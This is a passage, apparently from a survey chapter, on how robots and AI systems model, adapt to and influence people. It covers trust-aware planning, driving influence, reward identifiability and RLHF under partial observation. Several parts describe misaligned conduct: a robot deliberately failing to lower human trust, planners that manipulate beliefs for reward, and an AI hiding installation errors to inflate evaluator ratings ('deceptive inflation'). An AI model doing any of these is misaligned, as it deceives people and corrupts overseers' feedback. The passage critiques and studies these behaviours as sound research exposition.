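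The robot starts with five equally likely values of α, the probability that the person switches to its direction after a disagreement. The values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If the person insists on their own direction, each value's probability becomes proportional to 1 − α, and the average estimate of α falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If they insist again, it falls to 0.17. If they had switched the first time, it would have risen to 0.75. These figures leave out a small allowance for random actions. The robot keeps pushing for the better direction if the person seems adaptable, and otherwise gives way.

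In an online test of this, 69 people clicked buttons to turn a simulated table. The table started slightly turned towards the worse position to encourage people to prefer it, and the researchers excluded anyone who preferred the robot's direction from the start. Each person worked with one of three robots. One always insisted on the better direction, one learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them, and one estimated α.

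Of the people whose robot estimated α, 57 percent changed to the better direction, compared with 26 percent of those whose robot learned their preference (p = 0.036). Everyone whose robot always insisted changed, because they couldn't finish otherwise, but they rated their robot less trustworthy than people rated the one that estimated α (p = 0.048). Satisfaction did not differ significantly between these two groups.

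The study shows that a robot can persuade some people without losing the trust of the rest, but not that it needs to estimate α to do so. A robot that insisted for two steps with everyone and then gave way might have done about as well, and the researchers didn't test one.

The length of the assumed memory affected how the robot interpreted people's moves. In a pilot study with 30 people, the model used a memory of one step, and in 23 percent of cases the person and the robot kept switching directions at the same time, like two pedestrians trying to get past each other. When the person returned to their original direction, the robot interpreted this as adapting to the robot's previous move, so it didn't give way. With a memory of three steps, it could recognise that the person was going back to their own plan.

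Later work applied the same approach to other problems. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) allows for users who change their goal while a robot is helping them. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that teams in several settings performed significantly better when both the person and the robot adapted than when only the robot did, and that trust ratings were comparable.

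### Trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a fuller version of the table-clearing problem. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The team earns 1 for successfully moving a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. There is no penalty for dropping a bottle, but the penalty is 4 for dropping the can and 9 for breaking the glass. If the person steps in and moves the object, the team earns 0.

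The researchers' model, called a trust-POMDP, treats the person's trust as a hidden state on a scale from 1 to 7. After each object, trust changes to a new level that varies randomly around an average, which depends on the previous level and on what happened. The researchers estimated these changes using data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and reported their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, with larger drops when trust had been higher.

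Trust affects p, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with a particular object. The person lets the robot continue with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−v)), where v = p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure)

This is noisy rationality with β = 1, since stepping in is worth 0. The table shows its predictions for three levels of p.

| Person's belief that the robot will succeed | Lets it take a bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
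|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Trust hardly matters for a bottle but makes a large difference for the glass, so it makes sense for the robot to build trust by handling the bottles and leave the glass until last.

The researchers compared this robot with one that ignored changes in trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. In an online experiment with 201 people, teams with the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly more (p = 0.006). People stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass. In an experiment with 20 people and a real robot, nobody stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass fell by 71 percent. The robot never dropped anything in either experiment.

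These are good results for a simple idea, but they don't isolate the benefit of estimating trust, because a robot that always moved the safest objects first would have behaved in much the same way. The evidence for trust as a hidden state is also modest. Adding trust to the model of people's choices improved the log-likelihood from −156.4 to −153.4, a small gain for at least three extra parameters.

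The model produced stranger behaviour when Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90 percent chance of dropping the glass. Too much trust then becomes a problem, because it is better for the person to step in. The researchers also let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. In the best policy they found, the robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person stops it, their trust is already low and the robot goes on to the glass. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower their trust, so that they will step in when it reaches for the glass.

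In simulation, this policy earned an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that tried to keep trust as high as possible. The researchers did not test deliberate failure with real people, who might draw conclusions that the model leaves out, such as that the robot is broken.

Trust in this model is a single number that covers everything the robot can do, and it depends only on how well the robot performs. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), changes in trust also depend on the kind of incident the robot encounters and whether the person takes over.

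### Learning from one meeting to the next

Adaptability and trust are states that a designer chose in advance. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, instead had the robot learn a compact description of the other agent's strategy, which they call a latent strategy. The robot learns how its own behaviour is related to the other agent's future strategy, without needing to predict every small movement, and then acts to guide that strategy towards a useful one. In air hockey, for example, the direction of a robot's shot could affect where its opponent waits for the next. The method did better than the alternatives in several simulations and in a real air hockey game.

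A learned strategy can capture patterns that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to interpret. A designer can check whether a trust score of 6 is plausible by asking the person, but can't check the numbers inside a neural network this way.

People also change because they learn how a machine works. The Lunar Lander study assumed that a player's mistaken idea of the controls stayed the same, and its assistant used that idea to correct their actions. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) models how someone operating an unfamiliar robot revises their idea of it by acting and watching what happens. The robot then plans its movements to help them learn to operate it better, which should leave them less dependent on correction.

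### Why influence fades

In their 2016 driving studies, Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver would respond to the same manoeuvre the same way each time. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a robot built on this assumption when people meet it repeatedly. They used the 2016 best-response model and rewarded a simulated car for slowing people down. Forty-five people online and ten in a driving simulator each met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

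The online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often by the end, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely given way at the start. The people in the simulator also got further along the road in their last meetings than in their first. They had practised without the robot until they scored at expert level, so general improvement at driving is unlikely to explain the whole change.

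This is an important limit on the earlier results, although the test was hard. Participants earned points for making progress and the robot earned reward for preventing it, so participants had a strong incentive to counter the robot. Drivers might resist less if a car were only changing lanes.

Sagheb and colleagues propose a model in which people change at two speeds:

u_H = π(x, z)

z′ = g_s(x, u_R, u_H, z, φ)

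φ′ = g_l(x, u_R, u_H, φ)

In this model, z is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and π gives the action they take under it. The variable φ covers only the slow part of the internal state, which determines how the person changes strategy. The fast and slow transition rules are g_s and g_l. For example, a driver might slow down whenever the robot merges (a change in z), but stop doing so after several merges (a change in φ).

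Two earlier methods are special cases of this model. It becomes the 2016 best-response model if z is only the driver's knowledge of the robot's plan and there is no φ. It becomes a latent-strategy method if φ is constant and the robot uses the QMDP shortcut. Both methods leave out slow changes in φ, which would explain why their influence on people fades.

The researchers first tried the full model on simulated drivers who became more aggressive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six meetings. Over 100 meetings, a car using the model slowed these drivers more than one using the best-response planner, and had fewer collisions. However, the model already included the two roles a driver could switch between, which no designer would know about real people.

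They then tested the full model with 20 people, who each met three versions of the car 60 times. One used the best-response model, one added random noise to that model's actions, and one used the full model. The full model slowed people down the most. The reported p-values are all below 0.001, but the analysis seems to have treated 600 trials as independent when they came from only 20 people.

Participants also found the full-model car harder to predict, which may explain much of its success. In a separate study, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone that used a simpler approximation. Its planner had a bonus for keeping people uncertain about the drone's aims, unlike an information-gain bonus, which rewards reducing the robot's uncertainty about the person. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. It spent significantly less time backing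 away than a drone that used the best-response model.

### Trading influence against trust

Being near an unpredictable car is unpleasant. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) try to preserve a car's influence without losing people's trust. Their controller uses the same two-speed model for a car that must merge in front of one driver repeatedly. φ is now the driver's belief about how readily the robot yields, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The strategy z is how much weight the driver gives to making progress and to avoiding a collision. A driver who expects the robot to yield will push ahead.

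The robot can't observe φ directly, and φ affects the driver's actions only through z. BAIT therefore uses a particle filter with two layers. The upper layer has 20 guesses about φ, each with its own set of 50 guesses about z. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It moves each guess about φ slightly at random, since this belief changes slowly, and occasionally replaces one with a fresh guess.
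2. It moves each z about halfway towards the strategy that would be typical for its φ, with some noise.
3. It reweights the guesses about z by how well they explain the driver's last five actions under noisy rationality, giving older actions less weight.
4. It reweights each φ by how well its set of z guesses did, and by how assertively the robot has just driven, judged from measures such as the gap between the cars.

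Step 4 uses the evidence about the robot's own driving only when the cars are within 25 metres of each other and the robot is ahead. This evidence comes from an assumption about how people form beliefs, so if the robot cuts in closely, the filter lowers φ whether or not this particular driver noticed.

The planner then scores possible actions with a weighted sum of two costs:

w × influence cost + (1 − w) × trust cost

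(Mun and colleagues call the weight β, but here β is the rationality parameter.) Both costs depend on φ and on how uncertain the driver is. The table gives their values in the simulation for three beliefs (lower is better).

| What the driver believes | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot will never yield (φ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| It could go either way (φ = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
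| The robot will always yield (φ = 1) | 1.00 | 0 |

The influence cost is low when the driver has no idea what the robot will do, while the trust cost is low when the driver is sure, especially that the robot will yield. At each meeting, the version called BAIT-adapt uses the influence cost if fewer than 60 percent of its last five merges succeeded or if φ has risen above 0.7, and the trust cost otherwise.

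The planner treats safety and merging as a separate constraint, similar to the probability limit Hu and Fisac describe. In effect, it discards any plan whose predicted task cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, is too high.

The researchers simulated 30 series of 20 meetings. Drivers made the most progress against the version that used only the trust cost and the least against the one that used only the influence cost, with BAIT-adapt in between. When the researchers changed the trust cost to favour a robot that was predictably assertive, drivers made as much progress as they did against the predictably yielding one. Mun and colleagues conclude that a robot loses influence by being predictable.

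However, the simulated drivers were programmed to become aggressive when they were sure about the robot and cautious when they were unsure, so this result was largely built in. Real people may well give way when they are sure that a car will not. The simulated drivers in the 2025 study followed a different rule, becoming aggressive when the robot merged too often. A robot built on the wrong rule for how people adapt could push their behaviour in the wrong direction.

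The study with real drivers is more informative. Thirty people each encountered three versions of the controller 20 times in a driving simulator. The table shows their median ratings out of 7.

| Rating | Trust only | Influence only | BAIT-adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 2 | 3 |

BAIT-adapt held drivers back significantly more than the trust-only version (p < 0.01), and its effect did not differ significantly from the influence-only version's. People trusted it more than the influence-only car (p = 0.013), but their median rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. It made people just as uneasy as the influence-only car did. Switching between the two cost functions therefore reduces the trade-off between influence and trust only slightly.

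The filter's estimates of φ and z appeared accurate for these 30 people too, but nobody asked them what they believed. The researchers compared the estimates with values they calculated afterwards from the recordings, using the same assumptions about how φ, z and driving are related. A close match shows that the filter carries out the model's calculations well in real time, but it is not evidence that people held those beliefs.

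Finally, the researchers ran BAIT-adapt on a small electric vehicle that merged in front of another driven by a person. The method ran in real time, and the driver consistently gave way over ten encounters. In simulation, each step took about 0.11 seconds, partly because the planner looks ahead using only the average of its guesses. The road test had no other controller for comparison, so it shows that the method can run on a real car but not that it works better than the alternatives there.

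### Influence and manipulation

Sagheb and colleagues define an influential robot as one that improves its own performance "while manipulating the human's behavior". The definition doesn't require the person to benefit, and in their driving studies the person lost whenever the robot gained. The objection is that such a planner changes people's beliefs to increase its reward, and the reward has no term for whether those beliefs are true.

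The problem remains even when the robot and the person share a goal. Chen and colleagues' robot has the same reward as the person, but its best policy still includes pretending that it can't handle a bottle, so that the person rightly doubts its ability to handle the glass. The researchers describe this as matching trust to the robot's real abilities, and point out that their arm couldn't speak. A robot that can speak would create the same doubt honestly by warning the person about the glass. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) extends the table-carrying model to robots that can talk to their partners.

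One response is to reward transparency, as BAIT does. But BAIT's trust cost depends on how certain the driver is, and a driver can be certain and wrong. BAIT-adapt tends to cause this error. In trust mode it encourages the driver to expect it to yield, then switches modes and stops behaving that way once the expectation is strong enough. A better transparency term would compare what the driver expects with what the robot is going to do.

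Another reply is to limit how far a robot may change people's behaviour. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, add a reward for courtesy, which is highest when the other driver acts as they would have done if the robot weren't there:

courtesy = exp(−Σ P₀(u_H) log(P₀(u_H) / P(u_H | u_R)))

P₀ gives the probabilities of the driver's actions without the robot, and P gives them with it. In the earlier nudging example, suppose an attentive driver would brake 5 percent of the time without the robot. The robot scores 1 if it leaves that figure unchanged, but only 0.16 if its nudge raises the figure to 88 percent.

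Wang and colleagues simulated cars merging into a roundabout. Merging cars that optimised only for courtesy kept an average of 10.3 metres from the other car, compared with 8.7 metres for selfish ones. The two cars also got past each other slightly sooner when the merging car was courteous. The other car was a simulated follower that was given the merging car's plan, so real traffic might not go as smoothly.

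A courtesy term gives some protection against a pushy robot, but it also discourages probing, which works by changing what people do. It would also penalise the table-carrying robot for steering someone towards the safer direction. It measures changes in behaviour during a single encounter, so it could miss a slow change in what someone expects from robots in general.

Sagheb and colleagues also argue that influence is inevitable, because people learn to cut in front of a car that always gives way and to keep back from one that never does. This is a good answer to anyone who wants robots to have no influence at all, but it doesn't justify choosing actions for their effect on people's beliefs. The researchers themselves define influence as a change that raises the robot's reward, and a designer can decide whether to plan for that.

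These experiments don't show whether such planning deceives people, which is partly a factual question. In the driving studies of 2025 and 2026, researchers asked participants whether they could predict the car, but didn't test whether their predictions were right.

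## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

More data would probably improve many of the estimates described so far. But some uncertainty would remain even if a robot had watched someone long enough to learn their policy, which is how likely they are to take each action in every situation. The robot would still have to infer the reward function behind that policy, and many reward functions can produce the same policy. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data would single it out.

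### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose someone walks from a sofa through a hall to the kitchen for coffee. They may not care about the hall, or they may enjoy entering it and dislike leaving it by an equal amount. They will take the same walk in either case.

Andrew Ng and colleagues described the general form of this ambiguity, potential shaping, in 1999:

R′(x, u, x′) = R(x, u, x′) + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

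Here u is the person's action and x′ is the next state. Φ is an arbitrary function that assigns a number to each state, and is unrelated to φ, the person's internal state. Any choice of Φ leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.

For example, let Φ be 5 in the hall and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Entering the hall then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Leaving one step later subtracts 5, which is −4.5 when discounted to the time of entering. Staying in the hall subtracts 0.5 per step, and the discounted total for staying forever is also −4.5. Over a whole route, the extra terms change the total by −Φ(x₀), which depends only on where the person started.

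Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state x by the same amount, Φ(x). The differences between actions don't change, so under noisy rationality even the person's mistakes are just as likely as before.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a simple count of what is missing. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n unknown numbers, one for each state. Their model is a version of noisy rationality in which people expect to keep choosing noisily and get a small bonus for varying their actions. For such a person, any value function V is compatible with the policy, and each one gives a different reward function:

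R(x, u) = (1/β) log P(u | x) + V(x) − γ Σ T(x, u, x′) V(x′)

An action can be attractive for what it provides now or for what it leads to, and the policy doesn't separate the two.

A perfectly rational person reveals even less, because an observer learns which action is best but not by how much. Random mistakes help, since their frequency shows how much worse each one is than the best action. Systematic mistakes can help too. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever their preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger of two rewards, so only the optimist's choice shows which reward they prefer.

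*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for continuous states and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimation method can resolve the ambiguity, because the competing reward functions generate identical data. Researchers can still choose one by adding a convention, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does. One such convention fixes the reward of a reference action in every state, which supplies the n missing numbers. But the convention provides no evidence about the person and can be wrong, for example if it sets the reward for standing still to zero everywhere and the person dislikes standing in the rain.

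### When the ambiguity matters

A robot may not need the exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. Data are good enough for a purpose if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. By this test, the actions of a noisily rational person are enough to predict what that person will do in the same environment and to find the best policy for them there. The bonus for entering the hall changes neither the prediction nor the best policy.

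Whether the robot attaches a reward to an action or to its result can matter once the action leads to a different result. Suppose the robot records the bonus as a reward of 4.5 for stepping towards the hall, and then someone locks the door. In the robot's model, each attempt still earns 4.5, so it predicts that the person will keep walking into the locked door. If the robot instead attached the bonus to arriving in the hall, it would have no data on the value of stepping towards the hall and staying put, because this had never happened before.

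Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If rewards can depend on the next state, the old data are compatible with any average reward for an action whose results have changed. The proof doesn't carry over to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A designer can therefore avoid this problem by assuming that rewards take this simpler form, but that assumption can cause other errors, as the locked door example shows.

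A robot assistant may face the same difficulty even in an unchanged house, because it can do things the person can't. If someone has always walked to the kitchen for coffee, their past behaviour includes no example of coffee being brought to them on the sofa.

Some researchers now try to recover less than the exact reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for one that preserves how an agent responds to another agent's policy, which is what a merging car would need to know about a driver. Even this can be impossible if the data come from a single pair of policies. The assumption of unlimited data also matters, because the paper's upper bound on the error grows as the agent's least likely action becomes rarer. A nearly rational person's mistakes are informative, but they are so rare that the robot might wait a very long time to see them.

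### The same person in different environments

Behaviour in a second environment may rule out some of the explanations that the first leaves open. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest route to square x in a maze. The agent may also value square y, which lies on some of those routes. After an experimenter moves the walls, the agent goes to y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which shows how much it values each.

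Amin and Singh distinguish this kind of ambiguity from the harmless kind that comes from changing units. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, makes no more difference than counting in cents instead of dollars. They proved that an experimenter who can freely choose what each action does can remove everything else, provided that the agent is perfectly rational and its rewards depend only on the state. Their method has two stages:

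1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst.
2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

With 1,000 states, the first stage takes about 20 experiments, and about 7 more are enough to locate every reward to within 1 percent of the range.

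Nobody can rearrange a person's world this freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add or remove walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With only one maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5 on average.

Cao and colleagues found that observing a noisily rational person in two environments is usually enough to determine their reward function up to a constant. The person's policy in each environment gives an expression for the reward of every action in every state. With n states and k actions, setting the two expressions equal gives nk equations with 2n unknowns, which generally have one solution up to that constant if the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. Observing two people with the same rewards but different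 discount rates can also be enough. So can observing one person with a known deadline, under certain conditions, because their policy changes as time runs out while their rewards stay the same.

This is a strong result, but it assumes that the robot knows β, without which it can't determine the scale of the rewards. If the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. The equations may also have no solution, which is useful because the robot could then infer that its assumptions about the person are wrong.

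### Separating what people want from how they choose

Observing someone in many environments works only if the robot already knows how they turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a robot that doesn't know this. They describe a policy as the output of a planner, p, applied to a reward function:

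policy = p(R)

The planner includes all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Suppose a person makes coffee every morning. At least three explanations fit:

- They like coffee, and a rational planner chooses what they like.
- They hate coffee, and an anti-rational planner always chooses what they like least.
- Their planner is indifferent to rewards and makes coffee whatever they like.

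The second explanation works for any behaviour. If a planner p with reward R produces a policy, then a planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative will produce the same policy with reward −R. This is true in every environment, so moving the walls won't help tell the first two explanations apart. The third is even more flexible, because the indifferent planner is compatible with every reward function.

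Under Bayesian updating, explanations that make identical predictions keep their initial relative probabilities, however much the robot observes. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post discussing this argument, points out that this wouldn't matter for a scientific theory, since either version would predict equally well. It matters a great deal for a robot meant to help, because maximising R and maximising −R call for opposite actions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the robot does, some compatible reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

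### Whether simplicity helps

The obvious response is that an anti-rational coffee drinker is an absurdly complicated hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument has four steps:

1. A program for any compatible pair can produce the person's policy with a few extra instructions, by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
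2. A program for the policy needs only a few extra instructions to produce the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. That pair is therefore close to the simplest possible. So is a planner that maximises immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so the reasonable pair and its opposite are about equally complex.
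4. The reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the policy, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong pairs.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth as a conjecture, and some of their reasons for it are stronger than others.

One reason is that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But a person's policy already includes what they would pay in each case, so this detail adds to the complexity of every compatible pair. A better reason is that people disagree about which choices are irrational, so settling on one account takes information that isn't in the policy. However, the reasonable accounts may differ only in ways that don't matter to the robot, and the person could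 want coffee under all of them. The last reason, that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, is only weak evidence.

The conjecture is also open to doubt. If people choose actions by pursuing goals, the shortest program for their policy might contain those goals and a planner. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the indifferent one, and a few instructions could determine which is simpler. The usual way of favouring simplicity halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But a difference that small depends on the programming language, which is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants.

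The third step doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to establish the practical conclusion that simplicity gives no reliable reason to prefer a person's reward function to its exact opposite.

### Learning how people make mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about people that it can't infer from their behaviour. One such assumption is that people are noisily rational. In a single choice, an anti-rational person has a negative β, and designers rule this out by assuming that β is positive. People seem to make similar assumptions about one another, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

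An assumption of this kind doesn't have to specify every bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, then used it to infer rewards. They tried two ways around the impossibility result. In the first, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, they assumed that people are close to rational, started with a network trained to plan optimally, and adjusted the planner and rewards together.

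The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some planned optimally, and others gave in to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about what their actions would do. Each type had one version with random errors and one without. The table shows the reward a planner could earn using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model of the demonstrator | Without random errors | With random errors | Overall |
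|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that starts out optimal, then adjusts | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal choices | 96 | 48 | 72 |
| Network that adjusts with no starting assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument well. Without known rewards or an initial assumption of rationality, the network learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrators wanted. With either one, it did better on average than networks that assumed a fixed model.

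Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from planning imprecisely with a neural network far outweighs the benefit of learning biases. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for the network trained on known rewards. Their averages are more favourable to learning, because the exact planner did very badly when demonstrators made random errors. It did well with most of the systematic biases, perhaps because finding the best square was enough in these grids.

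The method also assumes that people plan the same way across tasks, but their biases may differ between situations. And someone has to supply the known rewards. In the Lunar Lander study, for example, behaviour wasn't the only evidence, because the researchers had set the tasks and knew the goals from the instructions.

### Evidence other than ordinary actions

Knowing how a person reached a decision could also help an observer infer what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two reward functions are opposites, but they lead to the same call. If the player were a program, its code could show whether it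 had estimated its chances from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour. The observer would still have to know what the variables in the code stood for, and working out the equivalent for a human brain would be much harder.

Asking people is easier, but an answer is also an action. An anti-rational person would give the wrong answer, so the robot still has to assume that people mostly say what they mean.

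With that assumption, people's answers can settle questions that their ordinary behaviour can't. Skalse and colleagues consider people who choose between short stretches of behaviour with noisy rationality. With unlimited data, these comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step. In the earlier example, the robot could ask whether someone would rather walk into the hall or have nothing happen. The bonus for entering would no longer cancel out, because the comparison stops before the person leaves. This precision depends on the exact form of the noise. If people never made mistakes, their comparisons would reveal only an order of preference, which isn't always enough to choose between actions with uncertain results.

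### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators compare two examples of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. If evaluators see everything and choose with noisy rationality, unlimited comparisons are enough to find the best policy.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when human evaluators see only part of an AI system's behaviour. In their model, an evaluator forms beliefs about what happened and compares the expected rewards under those beliefs. In one example, an AI system installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the reward is 5 for a success, −2 for a failure with a visible error, and −3 for a failure with a hidden error. If an evaluator sees a log without errors and thinks there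 is a 90 percent chance that the installation succeeded and a 10 percent chance that the system hid an error, the expected reward is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−3) = 4.2.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it gives both success and a hidden failure a value of 4.2. A system that can't complete the installation will learn to hide the error. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the system makes its performance look better than it is. They also define overjustification, in which the system accepts a worse result to make a good impression. They proved that, if what happened determines what evaluators see, any policy that is best according to RLHF but not actually best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

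A developer could instead include the evaluator's beliefs in the model, just as a robot can allow for a person's false belief about a cupboard. The system would then know that 4.2 is an average of two values. But many pairs of values have that average:

| Value of success | Value of a hidden failure | Value of a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 4.2 |
| 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the last row, hiding a failure is better than succeeding, and no number of comparisons between clean logs and visible errors would rule this out. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results, but in some cases it disappears. For example, suppose the evaluator also sees a second kind of log, which they think is equally likely to mean success or a hidden failure, and their comparisons show that they value it at 1. Then only the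 first row fits both logs.

This calculation requires the system to know what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator thought a clean log meant an 80 percent chance of success instead of 90, a value of 6 for success and −3 for a hidden failure would also give 4.2. In small experiments, Lang and colleagues found that modelling the evaluator's limited view can improve the results, but they caution that such a model is difficult to obtain.

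*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the theory by describing an evaluator's beliefs as a list of features they think the behaviour has, each with a strength. The ambiguity disappears if the model is "complete", for example when the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The two kinds of log meet this condition for success and hidden failure. But if an evaluator never considers that the system might be hiding errors, hidden failures don't affect any of their comparisons, so their feedback contains no information about how bad they would consider one to be, even if the system models their beliefs perfectly.

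## When the model of the person is wrong

Bayes' rule divides probability among the states on the robot's list. The probabilities still add up to 1 if the person's real state is not on the list or the action model describes their behaviour badly. Such misspecification can lead the robot to assign high probability to a wrong state, whereas ambiguity, which can remain even when the model is correct, leaves it uncertain.

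The person is again between two cups, with A on the left and B on the right. This time they want neither cup and are heading for a third place that isn't on the robot's list. Their route takes them six steps left and four steps right. With β fixed at 1, the four steps right cancel four of the steps left. The remaining two steps left give odds of e² to 1 in favour of A, so the robot assigns cup A a probability of 0.88.

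The walk is poor evidence for A. Someone choosing every step at random would be more likely to produce it than someone with β = 1, whichever cup they wanted. A robot with a fixed β can't account for this, because it only compares A with B. Suppose the robot instead gives even odds to β = 1 and β = 0, and estimates β and the cup together. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 0.25.

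| Combination | Probability of this walk | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wants A, β = 1 | 0.00080 | 0.28 |
| Wants B, β = 1 | 0.00011 | 0.04 |
| Wants A, β = 0 | 0.00098 | 0.34 |
| Wants B, β = 0 | 0.00098 | 0.34 |

The estimate for cup A is now only 0.62, and the probability of β = 0 has risen from 0.50 to 0.68, which suggests that the robot's model explains little of what the person is doing. If the person continues in the same way until they have taken 12 steps left and 8 right, the robot with a fixed β reaches 0.98 for cup A, while the robot that also estimates β stays at 0.62.

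This safeguard depends on which values of β the robot considers. With β = 0.4, someone who wanted A would step left about 60 percent of the time, as this person does. If the robot starts by giving β values of 0, 0.4 and 1 equal probability, then after 60 steps left and 40 right it assigns a probability of 0.90 to cup A. A low β fits both a careless person walking to A and a careful person walking somewhere else, because the two can behave alike.

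### Confidence in the model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this idea to keep a robot at a safe distance from people. They treated β as the robot's confidence in its model, not as a measure of the person's rationality. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks like a mistake to a robot that can't detect the spill.

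Their robot is a small quadcopter that has to cross a room where a person is walking. It repeats four steps:

1. It updates the probabilities of about ten values of β from the person's latest movement, using noisy rationality. A movement has a high Q-value if it keeps the total distance to the goal short.
2. It evens out these probabilities slightly, so that older movements count for less.
3. It predicts where the person could be at each future moment. A high β concentrates the prediction on the direct route to the goal, and a low β spreads it out.
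4. It rejects any point on its own path where the predicted probability of a collision is above 1 percent, allowing for the largest error it could make in following that path.

If the person might have several goals, the robot can estimate the goal and β together, as in the example with the cups.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the method to two robots with a fixed β, one very low (0.05) and one high (10).

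| What the person did | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
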